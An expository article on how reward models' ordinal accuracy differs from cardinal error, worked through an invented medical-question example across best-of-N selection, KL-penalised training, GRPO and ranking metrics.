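# Ordinal agreement and cardinal error in judging how well a learned objective matches intended preferences

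## Orderings, magnitudes and learned objectives

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number rating how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or safe answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. A developer collects many of these comparisons, fits the reward model to them, and uses its scores to choose among a language model's outputs or to train the language model further. Reward models are one kind of learned objective, which is a function that developers fit to data and then use to select or train a system that scores highly on it.

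Ordinal agreement is the degree to which two objectives put outcomes in the same order. Cardinal error is disagreement about the relative size of the gaps between outcomes. A reward model can rank every pair of answers as people do and still have a large cardinal error, because preferences can have magnitudes as well as an order. For example, someone may like one answer slightly better than a second and find a third far worse than either, but a ranking records only the order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that evaluations of reward models focus mostly on accuracy, the proportion of pairs in the right order, which measures only ordinal agreement.

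### A medical question with three answers

A small example shows how, using invented numbers that stay the same in every later section. A user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take two particular medicines together, and it is not. Answer A is correct and complete, explaining the danger and offering a safer alternative. Answer B is correct but says only "no". Answer D says the combination is safe, and a user who acts on it could end up in hospital.

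| Answer | Intended utility | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| A (complete and correct) | 10 | 10 |
| B (correct but terse) | 9 | 5 |
| D (dangerous) | −90 | 0 |
| Gap between A and B | 1 | 5 |
| Gap between B and D | 99 | 5 |

The intended utilities represent the preferences that the developer wants the reward model to capture. Both columns put A above B and B above D, so the reward model ranks all three pairs correctly. But it gets the sizes of the gaps wrong. In the intended utilities, the drop from A to the terse answer B is small and the drop from B to the dangerous answer D is 99 times as large, whereas the learned scores make the two drops equal.

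### What an ordering fixes and what it leaves free

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that better options get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an ordinal utility function as one whose numbers carry no information beyond the order. Such a function exists for any finite set of options if the person can compare every pair and the comparisons are transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as D, then A ranks at least as high as D). Any increasing transformation of the numbers represents the same preferences equally well, so the order alone gives no grounds for choosing between the original numbers and the transformed ones. For instance, cubing learned scores of 10, 5 and 0 gives 1,000, 125 and 0. The order stays the same, but the two gaps, which were both 5, become 875 and 125.

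A cardinal utility function carries more. It represents how far apart the options lie, and only one kind of transformation leaves that intact, the positive affine one:

u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

Multiplying by a changes the unit and adding b moves the zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Neither step changes the ratio of one gap to another. It is therefore meaningless that A has a 10 in both columns of the table, or that D has −90 in one and 0 in the other. Comparing the columns requires first removing differences in unit and zero point.

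In the example, multiplying the learned scores by 10 and subtracting 90 gives A and D their intended values of 10 and −90, but gives B −40 instead of 9. No choice of a and b makes all three answers match, because the ratio of the A–B gap to the B–D gap is 1 to 99 in the intended utilities and 1 to 1 in the learned scores. The mismatch that remains after rescaling is the cardinal error. On a scale from 0 (the worst answer) to 1 (the best), B is at 0.99 by the intended utilities and 0.5 by the learned scores.

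Economists argued for decades about whether magnitudes of this kind are legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the dispute to Vilfredo Pareto, who held in 1909 that social scientists could not accurately measure quantities of pleasure and should therefore use only ordinal comparisons. In the 1930s, John Hicks and Roy Allen wanted to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived magnitudes of utility from a person's preferences among gambles, without needing to measure pleasure. These magnitudes give no absolute level of utility, and they do not by themselves allow comparisons between people. If two annotators both put B at 0.99 of the way from D to A, it does not follow that the dangerous answer is equally bad for both. A developer who pools the judgements of many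 annotators into one intended utility must also assume how their scales correspond.

### From comparisons to scores

Pareto's difficulty has a counterpart in machine learning, where developers mostly collect comparisons because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score. The best-known procedure built on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow users' questions, then collects human comparisons and fits a reward model to them. Finally, the developer samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that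 high-scoring responses become more likely.

Each item of comparison data consists of a prompt x, the response that the annotator preferred, and the response that the annotator rejected. To turn such items into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ a function of the difference between their scores:

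P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. The learned gaps between A and B and between B and D are both 5, which gives a probability of 0.993 for each pair. The gap between A and D is 10, which gives 0.99995.

The developer then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice this means minimising a loss, averaged over all comparisons, which for a single comparison is

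loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.007 if the preferred response is 5 points ahead and rises to 5.007 if it is 5 points behind. The loss therefore penalises a wrongly ordered pair heavily, but widening a gap that already has the right sign reduces it by less and less. The gaps stay finite because annotators do not always agree. If 993 of every 1,000 judgements favour A over B, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 5. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that when the true choice probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form, the scores that minimise the expected loss reproduce those probabilities for the pairs that appear in the data. When they do not have that form, the fit yields only the closest approximation the model allows.

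The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The three learned scores in the example could as well be 1,010, 1,005 and 1,000, and a score of 5 on a medical question need not mean the same quality as a score of 5 on a request for a poem. Doubling all the scores, however, would change the predicted probabilities. Bradley-Terry scores therefore have a unit, and the gaps between them measure how consistently people choose one answer over another. If annotators pick the complete answer over the terse one 99.3% of the time, and the terse one over the dangerous one equally often, the fit gives exactly the scores in the example. The equal gaps don't show that the two improvements matter equally, because near-unanimous choices can concern trivial improvements as well as vital ones,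 as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*.

### How the scores shape a policy

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers apply a reward model to a policy in two main ways.

One is selection, as in best-of-N, where the language model draws N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The user gets A if it is in the draw, and B if the draw contains only B and D. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, so the cubed scores would lead to the same choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that reward models in general need only be a monotonic transformation of the true reward, a property it calls order consistency. This is right for selection among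 responses to a single prompt.

The other is training, the last step of RLHF. Here the developer changes the policy itself so as to maximise

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

In this expression, π is the policy under training and π₀ is a reference policy, normally the language model before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀, and the coefficient λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include this KL penalty because the reward model represents what people want imperfectly and because they want to preserve the language model's existing abilities.

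Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives the solution in closed form. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The odds of B against D therefore change by a factor of e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their learned scores, so the gap determines how strongly training suppresses the dangerous answer in favour of the terse one. Multiplying all the scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10, so a developer can compensate for a wrong unit by tuning λ, but not for wrong ratios between gaps. The ordinal view is sound for best-of-N on one prompt but does not carry over to this kind of training.

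### Regret

To say how much a mismatch matters, one needs a measure of its cost. Regret is the intended utility lost by following the learned objective instead of the intended one. Write U(π) for the average intended utility of the responses that a policy π gives. Then

regret = U(policy chosen by the intended utility) − U(policy chosen by the learned objective),

where both choices come from the same set of available policies.

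In the simplest setting, each policy gives a single response, and the system always picks the one with the highest score. Kang calls the loss in this setting temperature-zero regret. In the running example it is zero, because A ranks first in both columns. If a faulty reward model swaps A and B, it misorders one pair, and the regret is 10 − 9 = 1. A reward model that swaps B and D also misorders one pair, but its regret depends on which responses are available. If A is available, the system still picks A, and the regret is zero. If only B and D are available, it picks D, and the regret is 99. Regret is measured in units of the intended utility and counts only mistakes that change what the system picks.

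Kang compares this measure with a stricter one, KL-regularised regret, which also includes the KL penalty and is zero only when the learned scores produce the same trained policy as the true ones. A reward model can identify the best response to every prompt and still do badly by the stricter measure. Learning the best response also appears to be easier than learning the whole policy. For fixed comparison data, Kang proves that the number of comparisons needed to bring expected temperature-zero regret below a small value ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε), whereas the earlier guarantee for KL-regularised regret requires a number proportional to 1/ε. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the best response always leads the others by some minimum margin, which may not hold for real annotators and responses.

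With real preferences, nobody can compute regret directly, because the developer does not know the intended utility. Experimenters therefore substitute a known scoring function, called the ground-truth reward. They can then train a reward model on comparisons derived from the ground-truth reward, optimise a policy against the reward model, and score the policy with the ground-truth reward.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader definition that covers any change of policy, including changes that stop short of the optimum. It measures how much true reward a system loses by moving from one policy to another that does at least as well by the learned objective. When every policy gives a single answer to the medical question, this loss cannot be positive, because the learned scores rank the three answers correctly. Language models, however, spread their probability over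 many answers, and the average utility of such a mixture depends on the size of the gaps between answers. A move that raises the average learned score can therefore lower the average intended utility, even though every pair of answers is in the right order.

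## Working out what the objective's use requires

Whether cardinal error does harm depends on how the developer uses the scores. For any particular use, the developer can find out by identifying which changes to the scores would leave the system's behaviour unchanged. If doubling every score makes no difference, for example, the learned objective need not share its unit with the intended utility. When the two differ only by such changes, the system behaves as it would under the intended utility, and the regret is zero.

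Suppose that before any selection or training, the language model responds to the medical question by giving the complete answer A with probability 0.2, the terse answer B with probability 0.7 and the dangerous answer D with probability 0.1. The average intended utility of this reference policy is 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 − 0.1 × 90 = −0.7, so one dangerous answer in ten outweighs the value of the other nine.

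### Selecting an answer

If a system chooses once from a fixed list of known outcomes, the objective only has to rank the best outcome first, because the order of the rest doesn't affect the choice. Best-of-N requires more of the ranking to be right, because the list changes with every draw and a response that usually comes second may be the best one available.

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is optimal for best-of-N. Such a model orders every pair of responses as the intended utility does, so in any draw of N responses, the one it scores highest also has the highest intended utility. No other reward model could select a better response from that draw. Since this holds for every draw, no other reward model could do better on average.

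The proof uses only comparisons between scores, so it still holds if the developer applies any strictly increasing function to them, even a different one for each prompt. In the medical example, best-of-4 returns D only if all four draws are D, which happens once in 10,000 times, and it returns A if at least one draw is A, which happens 59% of the time. The average intended utility is 9.6 whether the system ranks the draws by the learned scores, their cubes or the intended utilities.

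The function has to remain strictly increasing after the computer rounds its values. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, used 960 responses per prompt, with scores stored in a low-precision number format. Depending on the models and dataset, an average of only 6% to 40% of the stored scores for a prompt were distinct, so many responses tied. For N of 80 or more, these ties lowered the average rank of the selected response by only about 0.001 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. A transformation that moved the top scores closer together could have a larger effect.

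"Perfect" also has to mean perfect on the responses that the system actually draws, and above all on those near the top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this with a formula. Let u be a response's position among all the responses that the language model might give to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average intended utility of responses at that position. Then

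average utility of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The scores enter only through the positions u, so their magnitudes are irrelevant. The factor N · u^(N−1) weights each position, and the weight shifts towards the top as N grows. The chance that the selected response comes from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99^N, about 4% for N = 4 and 47% for N = 64. A reward model could order ordinary pairs almost perfectly and still choose badly in best-of-64, because the pairs that decide the outcome are rare in an ordinary sample. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, rank accuracy was 0.828, but true utility still fell once N became large enough. On real sets of candidate responses, they found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

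Deciding how many responses to draw requires more than a ranking. The system has to judge whether the likely improvement justifies the extra time and computation, and a ranking doesn't show how large an improvement is. Jacobson and colleagues draw one batch of responses, then a second only if the expected gain outweighs the predicted time and computation. They consider raw scores unsuitable for this because they aren't comparable across prompts, so they replace each score with the proportion of the language model's responses to that prompt that would score no higher. This puts every prompt on the same scale, but the scale measures how rare a response is, not how much better it is. In the medical example, D would get 0.1, B 0.8 and A 1. The step from D to B would be 3.5 times as large as the step from B to A, but in the intended utilities it is 99 times as large.

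### Training with a KL penalty

In training, the gaps between scores matter, and Kang's closed form for the best policy shows how. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation in full, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a shorter version, which runs as follows. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

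J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − λ · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all responses y. Now let π\* be the policy in Kang's closed form:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ · log( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + λ · log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the first formula leaves

J(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the only policy that maximises J.

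The formula for π\* shows which changes to the scores are harmless. Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies each numerator by e^(c/λ) and multiplies Z by the same factor, so the probabilities stay as they were. Rafailov and colleagues prove this result and treat scores that differ only by a constant per prompt as equivalent. Nothing else is free. Suppose two sets of scores lead to the same policy at the same λ. Subtracting one rearranged equation from the other gives a difference of λ · log Z − λ · log Z′, which is the same number for every response to that prompt. (In tasks with several steps, reward shaping allows some further changes.)

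The reward's unit can be chosen freely only if λ is rescaled to match, which is why *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) can absorb λ into the reward. Reward models differ widely in their units. Jacobson and colleagues found that the typical standard deviation of scores within a prompt was 0.63 to 0.97 for two reward models but only 0.005 to 0.01 for a third, ArmoRM. With λ at 0.1, a gap of one standard deviation would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 3,000 if the standard deviation is 0.8, but by only about 1.08 if it is 0.008. A developer who swaps one reward model for another and keeps the same λ may therefore get almost no optimisation, or far too much.

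A single λ normally serves all prompts, so changing it can correct an error in unit only if all prompts share that error. If the scores for medical questions are twice as spread out as they should be and the scores for poems are right, no single λ suits both. Small errors matter more when λ is low because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes, even a small gap between scores can then shift a large amount of probability. An error of 1 point in a gap changes the odds by a factor of 1.2 when λ is 5, and by a factor of 7.4 when λ is 0.5.

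### The medical question under training

With λ = 5, the learned scores of 10, 5 and 0 multiply the reference probabilities of A, B and D by e², e¹ and 1. The intended utilities of 10, 9 and −90 multiply them by e², e^1.8 and e^(−18). Dividing each set of products by its sum gives the trained policies.

| | Reference policy | Trained on learned scores | Trained on intended utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
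| Probability of A | 20% | 42.5% | 25.9% |
| Probability of B | 70% | 54.7% | 74.1% |
| Probability of D | 10% | 2.9% | about 0.00000003% |
| Average intended utility | −0.7 | 6.6 | 9.3 |

Training on the learned scores greatly improves on the reference policy, but the system still gives the dangerous answer about one time in 35. The learned gap between B and D is 5, so training multiplies the odds of B against D by only e¹, or about 2.7. The intended gap of 99 would have multiplied them by e^19.8, or about 400 million. Much of the effect of training on the learned scores is the unimportant improvement from B to A.

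No choice of λ repairs this, because the ratio of the gap between A and B to the gap between B and D is wrong, so correcting each gap requires a different λ. For training on the learned scores to shift the odds of A against B as the intended utilities do, the developer would have to raise λ from 5 to 25, and D would then keep a probability of 8%. To shift the odds of B against D correctly, the developer would have to lower λ to about 0.25, and the policy would then give A almost every time.

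A perfect ordering still guarantees that the best policy under the learned scores has an average intended utility at least as high as the reference policy's, because training multiplies the probability of a better response by a larger factor than that of a worse one. In the example, this guarantees only that the average is at least −0.7.

Best-of-2 uses the same learned scores as training, but only their order. It returns D only when both draws are D, which happens 1% of the time, and its average intended utility is 8.4. It also stays slightly closer to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.12 compared with 0.15 for training. When a developer trusts the order of the scores but not the gaps between them, selection can be safer than training.

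Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still needs correct magnitudes. The trained policy implicitly gives each response a score of λ · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If the annotators choose with the consistency that produced the learned scores in the example, and the fit is exact, DPO with λ = 5 produces the same policy, which gives the dangerous answer 2.9% of the time.

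The formula for J also gives the loss from training on the learned scores. If J uses the intended utility, this loss is λ times the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the ideal one. This KL-regularised regret is 2.9 in the example, and answer D accounts for 2.7 of it, although the system rarely gives that answer. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the same regret that depends on the variance of the scoring error. A constant error has no variance, so it adds no regret. The limit also contains a factor that grows when training makes responses much more common than they were in the sample on which the developer measured the error. The limit can be very loose. For the medical question, it is about 166 when the error is measured on the reference policy's answers.

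### Why partial optimisation exposes the magnitudes

The damage depends on how far training goes, and a lower λ lets it go further.

| KL coefficient λ | Probability of D, learned scores | Average intended utility, learned scores | Average intended utility, intended utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 2.9% | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 0.26% | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 0.002% | 9.97 | 9.44 |
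| 0.1 | practically 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

As λ approaches zero, both policies concentrate their probability on A. The odds of A against any other answer equal the reference odds times e^(gap/λ), which grows without limit for any positive gap, whether it is 1 or 99. Only the top of the ranking then matters, as when a system chooses once from a fixed list. By contrast, a very large λ keeps both policies at the reference. The sizes of the gaps therefore matter at intermediate values of λ, where training has shifted some but not all of the probability.

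At λ = 2 and λ = 1, training on the learned scores gives a higher average intended utility than training on the intended utilities. The learned scores exaggerate A's lead over B, so training moves more probability to A. But it also moves the policy further from the reference than such a small improvement justifies. At λ = 2, the KL divergence is 0.78, compared with 0.13 with the intended utilities. Once the KL penalty is counted, the learned scores do worse at every coefficient in the table. Whether that penalty reflects a real loss depends on how much the developer values what the reference policy already does well.

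A very small λ would work in this example because A is the best answer and the learned scores put it first. But a real language model can give an enormous number of responses, and if the reward model wrongly put a bad one first, training with a very small λ would lead straight to it. The KL penalty is partly meant to limit this exploitation of errors. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly run this kind of training for only a few passes through the data for the same reason. Training in practice therefore tends to stop in the region where magnitudes matter.

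Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, reach a related conclusion for a population of users with different preferences. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Their parameter β describes how sharply users' choices follow their own utilities. Without a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF grows no faster than the square of β. With one, it can grow exponentially in β, and for some ways of sampling the comparisons it is unbounded. The result shows that holding a policy near its starting point can make errors in the scores much more harmful, but it does not isolate cardinal error, because pooling users who disagree can also put responses in the wrong order.

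### Standardising scores within a group

Many developers train with policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly sample responses and adjust the language model so that the better ones become more likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the system samples a group of K responses to the same prompt, scores them and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage of response k = (r_k − μ) / σ.

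μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which applies the method to a model for catalytic materials, says the normalization is meant to reduce the effect of differences in reward scale across prompts.

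Suppose a developer multiplies all the scores for one prompt by a positive number a and adds b. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ. The new advantage is (a·r_k + b − aμ − b) / (aσ), which simplifies to the original, (r_k − μ) / σ. Both a and b can differ from prompt to prompt, so the zero point and unit of each prompt's scores don't affect the advantages. This solves the problem of incompatible units but discards information about which prompts matter more.

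For example, suppose a group for the medical question contains A, B and D once each. Their intended utilities of 10, 9 and −90 become advantages of 0.72, 0.70 and −1.41. Suppose another user asks for a limerick and gets three attempts with intended utilities of 0.10, 0.09 and −0.90. The gaps are a hundredth of the size, but the advantages are the same. Training therefore pushes as hard against the poor limerick as against a medical answer that could put someone in hospital. For a single prompt, dividing by σ has the same effect on the direction of training as using the raw scores with a KL coefficient of λσ, so a prompt with widely spread scores in effect gets a stronger KL penalty.

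Standardising scores within a prompt preserves the ratio between their gaps, so any error in that ratio remains. The learned scores of 10, 5 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training on them would treat B as average, whereas the intended utilities make it almost as good as A.

The exception is a group of two. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, standardising then keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. The two advantages have opposite signs and the same size, and that size doesn't change whether the pair is A and B or B and D. The method is then purely ordinal, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores is harmless, but even perfect intended utilities could not make training treat the dangerous mistake as worse than the trivial one. If all the scores in a group are equal, σ is zero and the advantage is undefined,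 as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. CatalyticMLLM avoids this by adding a small constant to the variance before taking the square root.

When responses are either right or wrong, the weight that standardising gives a prompt depends on its difficulty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight for large groups as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of correct responses. The weight is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. A small gain on a prompt that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore counts more than twice as much as the same gain on one that it solves half the time, whether or not anyone cares more about it.

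A variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation and uses the score minus the group mean. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends it when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates. Evidence on how much the change matters is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a Bradley-Terry reward model supplied the scores. Such scores are noisy, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies differences that may be only noise. With clean right-or-wrong rewards, the division had little effect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference on school mathematics problems. Dr. GRPO beat the standard method by 0.003 in one run and 0.018 in another, about the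 size of the variation between runs. The model had only a billion parameters and training stopped after 80 steps, so the result is weak evidence about longer training.

Dropping the division restores the size of the gaps, but the gaps still don't measure importance. Bradley-Terry gaps reflect agreement, and annotators may agree as readily on answers about limericks as on answers about medicines. Razin and colleagues scaled each whole reward model by one constant to compare reward models fairly, which keeps whatever information the scores contain about the relative importance of prompts. Standardising each group removes that information. To give more weight to prompts with higher stakes in training, the developer must either obtain scores whose gaps reflect those stakes or set the weights separately.

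### Requirements by use

The table below lists what each use requires. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses one of these uses, soft best-of-N, which samples one of the N responses with probability proportional to an exponential of its score. It therefore depends on magnitudes in the same way as training with a KL penalty. Another use is choosing between gambles, where a system weighs outcomes by their probabilities and so needs the ratios between gaps.

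| Use | Harmless changes to the scores | What must match the intended preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from a fixed list of known outcomes | Any change that keeps the best outcome first | The best outcome |
| Best-of-N with N fixed | Any strictly increasing function, which may differ between prompts | The order of the responses drawn, especially near the top |
| Deciding from raw scores whether to draw more responses | A constant for each prompt | The size of improvements relative to the cost of drawing |
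| Soft best-of-N | A constant for each prompt; a common multiplier if the temperature changes with it | Ratios of gaps, within and across prompts |
| Training with a KL penalty | A constant for each prompt; a common multiplier if λ changes with it | Ratios of gaps, within and across prompts |
| GRPO, groups of three or more | A positive multiplier and a constant for each prompt | Ratios of gaps within each prompt; the importance of prompts must come from elsewhere |
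| GRPO, groups of two | Any strictly increasing function, which may differ between prompts | The order of each pair; the importance of pairs and prompts must come from elsewhere |
| Choosing between gambles | One positive affine transformation for all outcomes | Ratios of gaps among all the outcomes involved |

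## Measuring agreement on orderings

Best-of-N and training with a KL penalty both depend on the reward model ranking responses in the intended order. To measure ordinal agreement, the developer compares the reward model's ranking of a sample of responses with human judgements and counts how often the two match. The result depends heavily on which responses are in the sample and how consistent the judgements are.

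### Collecting the comparisons

The developer first chooses prompts like those that users will send. Prompts from public tests are a poor choice because the models involved may have learned from them. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations between users and chatbots, and checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used tests.

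Each prompt needs at least two responses and a label that marks the better one. The label can be a person's vote. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, called Preference Proxy Evaluations, partly from 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The label can also come from an objective check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. The benchmark uses such checks for a further 2,555 prompts, with 32 responses to each. These labels are more reliable than votes, but they record only correctness, and people also care about other qualities.

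Annotators sometimes judge two responses equally good. These ties have no right order to recover, so Frick and colleagues leave them out when they compute accuracy. If the ground truth is a number, the developer can leave out pairs with nearly equal values. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for robots and count only pairs whose true rewards differ by at least 1% of the scale.

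A reward model may give two responses the same score. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts such a pair as wrong, because it requires a strictly higher score for the preferred response. Half credit would be fairer if the system breaks ties at random. The rule matters most for reward models that produce few distinct scores. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) also requires a strictly higher score, and under that rule a language model that rated each response separately got only 43.8% of pairs right, which is worse than guessing. The same model got 58.2% when it judged the responses as a list. Frequent ties would explain the lower result, since language models tend to reuse the same few numbers when they give ratings.

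Malik and colleagues test ties with questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". They check that every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and that the lead of correct answers over incorrect ones is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The learned scores in the medical example would fail the second check, because the gap between the two correct answers, A and B, is as large as the gap between B and D. The intended utilities would pass it easily. The second check uses the sizes of gaps, which purely ordinal measures ignore.

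### Four measures on one ranking

Pairwise accuracy is the simplest measure:

pairwise accuracy = pairs in which the preferred response scores higher / pairs compared.

The learned scores in the medical example order all three pairs correctly. Two faulty versions of that reward model, each with the scores of two neighbouring answers swapped, show how the measures treat mistakes. Swapping A and B gives the order B, A, D, and swapping B and D gives A, D, B. Each version orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%.

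Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the best response scores above all other candidates. *RewardBench 2* uses it, with one correct response and three incorrect ones for most prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines a general ranking accuracy that covers both measures. It requires one preferred response to outscore K others, and pairwise accuracy is the case where K is 1. On the medical question, the A–B swap fails the top-1 test and the B–D swap passes it.

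Top-1 accuracy is harder to achieve than pairwise accuracy because one wrong comparison involving the best response makes the whole prompt count as a failure. In Zhou and Li's tests of 24 reward models, the best model got 70% of pairs right but ranked the right response first among four only 49% of the time. If its three comparisons for each prompt were independent, the second figure would be 0.7³, or 34%. The actual figure is higher because all three comparisons involve the same preferred response, so a model that underrates that response tends to get several of them wrong together. Random guessing also scores 50% on pairs but only 25% when choosing one response out of four. This explains part of the drop of about 20 points that Malik and colleagues report when leading reward models move from *RewardBench* (2024), which offers one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, to the newer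 benchmark.

Kendall's tau compares two complete rankings by counting pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Each faulty reward model has two pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Spearman's rho uses the distance that each item moves between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. In the A–B swap, A and B each move one place and D stays put, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. The B–D swap has the same value.

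| Reward model | Order | Pairwise accuracy | Best answer first? | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores | A, B, D | 100% | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A–B swap | B, A, D | 67% | No | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B–D swap | A, D, B | 67% | Yes | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tau and pairwise accuracy carry the same information when there are no ties and the developer compares every pair. If a is the share of pairs in the right order, the share in the wrong order is 1 − a, so

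τ = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

An accuracy of 67% therefore means a tau of 0.33, and 50% means a tau of 0. If the reward model gives some responses equal scores, the formula still holds as long as accuracy counts each tied pair as half right.

Rho penalises one large displacement more than several small ones. With four items, moving the top item to third place misorders two pairs. Swapping the first item with the second and the third with the fourth also misorders two pairs. Tau is 0.33 in both cases, but rho is 0.4 for the single move and 0.6 for the two swaps.

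Many benchmarks mark one response as the best and compare it with each of the others, but don't check the order of the rest. For the medical question, such a benchmark would compare A with B and A with D, so an objective that swaps B and D would get full marks. But when best-of-N draws only B and D, that objective picks the dangerous answer. A developer who cares about such cases has to include comparisons among the inferior responses.

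The developer should also compute tau and rho separately for each prompt, then average each across prompts. Pooling responses to different prompts into one ranking makes the correlation depend partly on the arbitrary constant added to each prompt's Bradley-Terry scores.

### How the choice of pairs changes the score

Accuracy is an average over the pairs the developer collected, and it can depend more on the mix of pairs than on the reward model. Suppose the developer draws two answers to the medical question at random from the reference policy, which gives A 20%, B 70% and D 10% of the time, and draws again if they are the same. The pair is A and B 61% of the time, B and D 30%, and A and D 9%. If the developer instead draws from the policy trained on the learned scores with λ = 5, D is much rarer, and 89% of pairs are A and B.

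| Source of the pairs | Accuracy of the A–B swap | Accuracy of the B–D swap |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair once | 67% | 67% |
| Reference policy | 39% | 70% |
| Trained policy | 11% | 94% |

The A–B swap loses 1 unit of intended utility, while the B–D swap can lose 99. Yet the B–D swap has the higher accuracy on both policies' answers, and its accuracy rises as the dangerous answer becomes rarer. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so any weighting by lost utility has to be added separately.

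Even without such extreme stakes, pairs differ in difficulty. Krack and colleagues could measure this because they took their true rewards from a simulator. Their reward model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did worse on closer pairs, as expected, but also on pairs that were further apart. They explain that when an object slips from the robot's gripper, the reward can drop sharply while the camera image hardly changes.

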